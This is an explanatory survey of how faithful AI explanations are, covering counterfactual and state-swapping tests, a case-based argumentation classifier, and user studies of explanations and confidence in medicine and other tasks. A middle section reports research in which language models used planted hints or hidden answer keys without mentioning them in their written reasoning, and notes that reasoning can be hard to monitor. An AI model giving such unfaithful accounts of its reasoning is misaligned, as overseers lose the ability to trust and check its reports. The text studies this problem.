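A counterfactual test changes one thing in the scene and checks whether the decision and the explanation both change as they should. For example, a tester might add a pedestrian to a photograph of an empty crossing at a green light. The car's decision should change from "go" to "stop", and its explanation should cite the pedestrian. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the decision still changes to "stop", but the explanation cites a red light. The tester can easily spot the mistake because the light in the photograph is still green.

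The test can also detect concept leakage. If someone adds an ambulance to a picture of an empty road and the car stops while still reporting no red light and no pedestrian, something outside the explanation changed the decision.

The main weakness of these tests is that testers only try the changes they think of. Someone who didn't think of ambulances when writing the rule may not think of them when testing it. Edits also have side effects. For example, a pedestrian pasted into an image may have sharp edges and no shadow, and the network may respond to those flaws.

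Suppose a separate network writes a self-driving car's explanations and receives only the image and the final decision, with no information from inside the decision system. When it detects a pedestrian and the car has stopped, it writes "because of a pedestrian". This network would pass every test in which someone adds a pedestrian and the car stops, because the added pedestrian changes both the decision and the text. Testers would catch the problem only on images where the two networks make different mistakes. To find out whether a particular internal value caused the decision, they have to change that value directly.

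### Swapping internal states

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues described a test called an interchange intervention. Researchers run the system on image B and record the internal state that supposedly stands for "red light". They then run it on image A, replacing A's red-light state with B's. They use the rule to predict the label A should get if only its red light were changed to match B's. Researchers repeat this for many pairs and report how often the system's label matches the prediction.

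For the car, three pairs are enough to tell a correct network from one that reports every pedestrian as a red light:

| Image A | Image B, source of the red-light state | Label the rule predicts | Correct network | Shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty road | red light only | stop | stop | stop |
| pedestrian only | empty road | stop | stop | go |
| empty road | pedestrian only | go | go | stop |

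In the middle row, the pedestrian is still there, so the car should still stop. The shortcut network had stored the pedestrian in its red-light state, so the swap deleted the only signal it had for stopping. On the unmodified images, both networks got every label right.

Hybrid systems have an advantage here because the developer fixes the position of each concept before the test begins. In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance where "red light" is stored, or whether it is stored at all, so researchers have to search for a part of the network that behaves in the right way. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025, under fairly mild assumptions, that such a search can match any network to any algorithm if there are no restrictions on how it reads the network's states. A good match may therefore reflect the search more than the network.

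The test can still miss errors. The XOR networks that had learned the digits the wrong way round would pass it, because swapping a state between images changes the label exactly as the rule predicts. The test shows that a state carries the identity of the first digit, but not that the value called "1" stands for the digit 1. It also won't reveal that ambulances affect the red-light state if no test image contains an ambulance. Finally, a swap can create a combination of states that never occurred in training, which makes a mismatch hard to interpret.

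None of these tests is difficult to run on a small hybrid system. The red-light swap needs two images and one assignment in the code.

### How often developers run such tests

It is hard to find figures on how many studies of neurosymbolic systems measure faithfulness. Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report it alongside accuracy, which suggests that most of the studies they reviewed did not. They list wrongly grounded symbols, incomplete traces and errors that cascade from one module to the next among the common failures of hybrid systems. Inspecting only the inference step would miss the wrongly grounded symbols.

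Other reviews report similar problems. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports inconsistent benchmarks and a lack of common ground for comparing systems. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) finds a "plethora of claims" about trustworthiness without a full empirical study of them. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), which analyzes 191 studies, advises caution about explainability even though the symbolic part is often readable. Outside researchers could not easily run the missing tests themselves, at least in the past. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) found that over 80% of the studies it assessed did not provide source code or details of the computing environment, and state swapping requires access to the system.

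*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers on explainability research in general, from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. A language model did the counting, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers. The 56% figure counts claims, so it includes papers with weak tests as well as those with strong ones.

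Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The most common check, also at 44.1%, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility, because an expert who knows that cars stop at red lights would approve of "stop, because there is a red light" whatever the network had detected.

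Tests with people are even rarer. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of papers over a decade included them. It also cites a survey of 300 papers from top conferences, in which one in five involved users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Both figures for tests with people are low, and they differ so much partly because they cover different sets of papers.

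Hybrid systems may well get fewer faithfulness tests than the 56% figure suggests, because the tests look unnecessary if a system's design is assumed to make its explanations faithful. Concept bottlenecks are a partial exception, since researchers routinely correct a concept and observe what happens to the label.

### Deep Arguing

In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni (2026) present a system that they say gives "faithful case-based explanations". It classifies an image by treating labeled examples as arguments for their own classes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the system picks five typical training images per class, 50 in total. These images can support others of the same class and attack those of different classes, and neural networks set the strength of every link.

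A new photograph joins the debate by attacking the examples that are irrelevant to it. The system then updates the strength of each argument repeatedly. If argument $i$ has a starting strength $\tau_i$ and the link from $j$ has weight $w_{ji}$ (negative for an attack), the update is

$$\psi_i \leftarrow \max\Bigl(0,\; \tau_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\psi_j\Bigr)$$

Each class has one target argument, and the class whose target ends up strongest wins.

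The system is accurate. It scored at most 1.3 points below an ordinary network with the same feature extractor on eight of nine datasets, and it scored higher on all three image datasets. The exception was a chess dataset, where it scored 75.9 and the ordinary network scored 82.4. As evidence of interpretability, Gould and Toni give one worked example, in which the system classifies a photograph as a ship. They report no removal, counterfactual or swapping test.

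The claim of faithfulness holds for the complete graph, because the system computes its decision from that graph. Gould and Toni acknowledge that the complete graph is too complex to read, so their explanation shows only two of the ten classes, ships and trucks, and only links with a weight above 0.25. The faithfulness of the complete graph does not establish that this smaller graph is faithful.

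Links too weak to appear in a filtered graph can together change the decision. Suppose the target for "ship" starts at 1 and is attacked by five examples, each with a strength of 1. One attack has a weight of 0.3 and the other four have 0.2 each. If the filter hides the four weaker attacks, a reader expects a final strength of 0.7. The system computes $1 - 0.3 - 0.8$, which is below zero, so the strength is 0. If "truck" ends at 0.5, the reader would expect the system to choose "ship", but it chooses "truck". Training pushes unimportant links toward zero, so this may rarely happen. A sufficiency test, which recomputes each decision from the visible links alone, would show how often it does.

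The names are also open to doubt. The system lets one image attack or support another only if it is more "exceptional". A network computes 64 features for each image and averages how far one image's features exceed the other's. These features have no names, so "exceptional" may not mean what a reader takes it to mean. In the example, the system dismisses only one of the ships as irrelevant to the new photograph, and Gould and Toni point out that this is the one photographed from above. The graph contains no variable for camera angle, so the angle is a reasonable guess by a person looking at the pictures. One could test it by entering photographs of other ships taken from above and checking whether the system still dismisses that example.

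The paper also says that its explanations justify how the training data give rise to a prediction. This claim is too strong, because the networks that set the links learned from the whole training set, but the explanation contains at most 50 images from that set.

### What language models write about their own reasoning

Researchers have tested the written reasoning of language models much more thoroughly than the explanations produced by hybrid systems, perhaps because a language model's design doesn't guarantee that its reasoning matches its decision process. The model generates its reasoning and then its answer, but the answer doesn't have to follow from the reasoning.

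Turpin and colleagues ran a counterfactual test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. In their written reasoning, the models justified the biased answers on other grounds. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

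Lanham and colleagues tested models' written reasoning in the same year. They cut it off partway, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler, and checked whether the answer changed. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on it. The models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger models relied on it less on most of the tasks.

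Those models are long obsolete and lacked the training that newer reasoning models get. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the hint test on reasoning models in 2025. They added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. They then selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since it had very probably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

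The test measures whether the model mentions one planted influence, so the result does not show that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the crucial distinction is whether the model needs intermediate steps to do the task. When they made the task too hard to do without them, the steps had to appear in the text, and models had difficulty hiding them. Written reasoning may therefore be fairly reliable about long calculations but unreliable about why the model favored one answer from the start.

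Newer results don't suggest that the problem is going away. Gani and colleagues found written hesitation that didn't reflect real doubt. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

### Sending the steps to a solver

Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a language model with a deterministic solver. The model translates the question into a chain of smaller questions, each with code in a language such as Python, and the solver runs the code to get the answer. Because the solver produces the answer, the model can't write one line of reasoning and base the answer on another. The method was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks.

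Lyu and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the solving step. The language model's translation step remains as opaque as before, and a hint can influence it. Suppose the driver behind the stopped car mentions that she is late and would rather not slow down, and the language model then sets the probability of a breakdown at 0.6 instead of 0.1. From that input, the solver correctly calculates the probability of a pedestrian as 0.29 instead of 0.71. The program records the calculation completely and faithfully, but it doesn't include the remark that changed the answer.

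The driver couldn't see this from a single program. Someone who ran the question twice, with and without the remark, could compare the two programs line by line and find that only the breakdown probability had changed. Comparing ordinary written reasoning the same way would show that the remark affected the answer, but wouldn't reliably show which part of the reasoning it changed.

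## Whether explanations and confidence help people decide

An explanation can match the decision process exactly and still not help the person who reads it. For example, a safety driver supervises a self-driving car and can override it. Researchers could test whether she understands how the car decides, whether she can predict what it will do in a new scene, whether she lets it act when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, and whether the two together make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

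Relying on a system more can leave joint accuracy unchanged. Suppose the system is right in a share $a$ of cases, and the person's final decision is right in a share $R$ of those cases and a share $W$ of the others. Then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = aR + (1-a)W$$

If $a$ is 0.8, an explanation that raises $R$ from 0.85 to 0.90 but lowers $W$ from 0.60 to 0.40 leaves joint accuracy at 0.80, because the person accepts more good advice but catches fewer mistakes.

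What people say about a system is even weaker evidence. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists perceived performance separately from measured performance, because a clinician can believe a tool makes her more accurate when it doesn't.

People also can't always follow steps that are open to inspection. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output and how it would change if the input changed slightly. Participants became less accurate as the number of operations grew.

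### Early experiments

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared confidence scores with explanations. Participants used census data such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, received help from a model, and then chose whether to submit their prediction or the model's. On their own they were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75%.

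In the first experiment, with 72 people, showing the model's confidence score made participants choose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, they relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But the score did not significantly improve their final accuracy. The same cases tended to be hard for both people and the model, and participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so they had no better answer to substitute when the model was unsure.

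In the second experiment, nine people saw bar charts of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. The charts had no detectable effect on when they relied on the model or on their accuracy, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Earlier studies had reported that explanations make people more accurate when they work with an AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of those studies the AI was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. In a case like this, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI improves their results, but they would do even better by leaving the decision to it.

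Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those shown highlights of the words that most influenced the AI reached 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

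On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes easily. When the AI's confidence was low, the researchers also showed people an argument for its second most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

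Even a completely faithful explanation can mislead people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its result. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, such as floor area.

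Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's prices. But they didn't follow the model more closely than participants who saw only the result of the eight-feature formula, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The formula priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than those who could not.

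The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the odd layout, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better in an experiment where everyone made an estimate before hearing about the model. Both results suggest that people need to look at the case as well as the explanation.

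### When to defer

Suppose a doctor who chooses between two diagnoses is right 75% of the time. A system states a confidence of 60% in half of her cases and 90% in the other half. Assume that the stated confidence is calibrated, that the doctor is equally good at both groups of cases, that either mistake does the same harm, and that she has to decide now. She should then keep her own diagnosis when the system states 60% and adopt the system's when it states 90%:

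| Policy | Right when the system states 60% | Right when it states 90% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the doctor | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always the system | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| The doctor at 60%, the system at 90% | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |

Only disagreements matter in practice. Assume also that doctor and system make their mistakes independently, that the two diagnoses are equally common, and that neither one is harder to recognize. If the doctor is right with probability $h$ and the system with probability $s$, then after a disagreement the system is right with probability

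$$\frac{s(1-h)}{s(1-h)+(1-s)h}$$

When the system and the doctor disagree, the probability that the system is right is 0.75 if it states 90% confidence and 0.33 if it states 60%, so the advice is still to follow the system in the first case and the doctor in the second. The advice changes if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the system is 90% confident that a patient has no cancer, but the doctor thinks the patient does. She still has a 25% chance of being right, so she should treat the patient if missing a cancer does more than three times as much harm as treating a healthy patient.

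The rule fails if the system is overconfident. If the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the doctor's overall accuracy drops to 72.5%, and she would do better without the system.

The rule can also fail if doctor and system find the same cases hard. Suppose the doctor is right in 55% of the cases where the system states 60%, and in 95% of the cases where it states 90%. Her average is still 75%, but the rule now gives 72.5%. She would do better to defer when the system is *less* confident, which gives 77.5%. She can't learn this from a confidence score, because it contains no information about her own accuracy on the case. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study would have done best on average by always following the model.

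To help the doctor, a system's confidence must also tend to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A system that stated 75% for every case could be perfectly calibrated but would give the doctor no reason to treat any case differently. Researchers measure this separation with a score called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The system in the example scores 0.70, counting ties as half.

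That is fairly realistic, since *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that language models typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. According to the paper, this limit means that a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by declining to answer.

### How people read a language model's explanation

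Users of a language model usually see no confidence score and have to judge the answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well users do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

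When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities on the same questions. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also considerably overestimated the models' accuracy.

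Longer explanations made people more confident but did not improve their judgment. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference that could be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example "I am not sure" with a low token probability. In this subset, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, as with the income predictions, their own answers were no more accurate, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

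These models are obsolete, and newer ones answer more such questions correctly. But the effect of length comes from how people read, so it may well persist.

### Concepts that people can see and change

Few controlled studies have tested hybrid systems' explanations on people, and most of them used concept bottleneck models. It is hard to find any that test whether people decide better when they see logical rules, a probabilistic program or the parameters of a cognitive model.

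The largest test of concept bottlenecks is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which reports two studies with 705 people. In the first, participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the model used six concepts such as "time pressure". In the second, they told two species of sparrow apart using six visible features, such as a striped chest. Everyone classified ten items and got no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of them.

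| Final decisions that were right | No support | Model's label only | Label and concepts | Label and concepts that people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, when the model was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

Showing concepts, whether or not people could change them, did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study compared with showing the label alone. In the email study, however, concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, 68% of decisions were right when people saw fixed concepts, which they could not change, compared with 55% when they saw only the label. The pattern may have been the opposite in the bird study. The overall figures imply that when the model was wrong, unassisted people were right about 70% of the time and people who saw fixed concepts only about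 half the time, though this difference was not statistically significant.

Participants mostly used corrections as designers intend. In the bird task, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. They left the other two thirds of the errors uncorrected, even though the researchers had picked photographs in which every feature was clearly visible. By comparison, the simulated corrections that Koh and colleagues used in 2020 corrected every error.

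About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the birds rises to 86%, which is barely significantly better than with the label only ($p = 0.049$). But people who change concepts may also be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference with the emails, so carefulness probably can't explain the whole gain. They conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard for people, the concepts are easy to recognize, and people actually use the controls. Two studies that differ in several ways are weak evidence for such general conditions.

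In both studies, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than people who saw only labels to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This may be a healthy reaction to seeing the system's errors.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottlenecks on 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions, on which the model was right 70% of the time. Seven doctors made a total of 93 changes to concept values, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

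The doctors agreed less often with the model's first diagnosis in cases where they changed concepts. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but the doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

In a second study, 104 people without special expertise played the card game blackjack with a model's advice. Those who also saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, made better moves than those who saw only the advice. For example, accuracy with the better of two models was 91.0% with concepts and 84.6% without. Letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve their moves further. Each group had only 13 people, so these figures are rough.

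Human corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's label, so the simulated results may not hold for real users. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weight the concepts differently than people do. For example, a doctor might correct the sign she considers most important when the model barely uses it.

### Evidence from medicine

Other medical studies of concept-based explanations are small too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six, the largest with 46 participants. Clinicians in that study judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases, but this measures their opinion, not their decisions. The review also compares three studies of prostate scans. Radiologists did not benefit from explanations that highlight parts of the image, while seven who used interactive concepts reported better understanding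 and scored the scans more accurately. The studies also differed in design, so the type of explanation may not have caused the difference in results.

So far, there have been more proposals and surveys about explanations that give reasons or rules than tests of how they affect decisions. Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, expects neurosymbolic explanations to increase medical experts' trust, but this is a position paper. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) used a survey and interviews to ask physicians what they thought of different explanations.

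Research on another medical AI system suggests caution about showing confidence scores. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested an AI system for breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, varying its explanations and stated confidence. High confidence scores made the clinicians trust the system more, rely on it too much and diagnose less accurately. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with it. In the deferral example, the doctor benefits from following a 90% score only because the score is accurate and she can't do better herself.

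Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% thought it important that an AI explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a marked region with a written report as the best explanation. Across all types of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. The study had no comparison group that saw no explanation, so that figure can't show whether explanations made participants more likely to trust false diagnoses.

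Doctors' reported trust in AI may also differ from how they act. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues showed that clinicians can express doubts about AI advice and still follow it. In a 2023 study by the same group, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, and experts did not benefit significantly.

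*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies and found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of them, clinicians who saw explanations were better than those who saw none at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

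### How a clear explanation can make decisions worse

A clear explanation does harm if it makes wrong advice as convincing as right advice. In the deferral example, the doctor reaches 82.5% accuracy because she keeps her own diagnosis whenever the system's confidence is 60%. If a fluent explanation persuades her to accept the system's diagnosis then too, her accuracy falls back to 75%, no better than without the system. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the unwarranted trust that such explanations can create the "white box paradox".

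The law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' study come close to a direct test. The researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones, so the arguments could not show how the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the argument for its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence. In the version that added a second argument when the AI's confidence was low, 63% of participants found its assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

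A faithful explanation can look worse than an unfaithful one and still be more useful. Suppose the car that reports pedestrians as red lights stops for someone at a green light. A faithful display would read "red light: 0.9". The safety driver may miss the error, as many participants missed wrong concepts in the sparrow study, but if she looks at the light she can tell that something is wrong. If a separate network wrote the explanation from the image and the decision alone, the display would read "stopped for a pedestrian". This is clear and fits the scene, so she would have no reason to doubt the car. She might then switch on the emergency rule, and the car would no longer stop for pedestrians.
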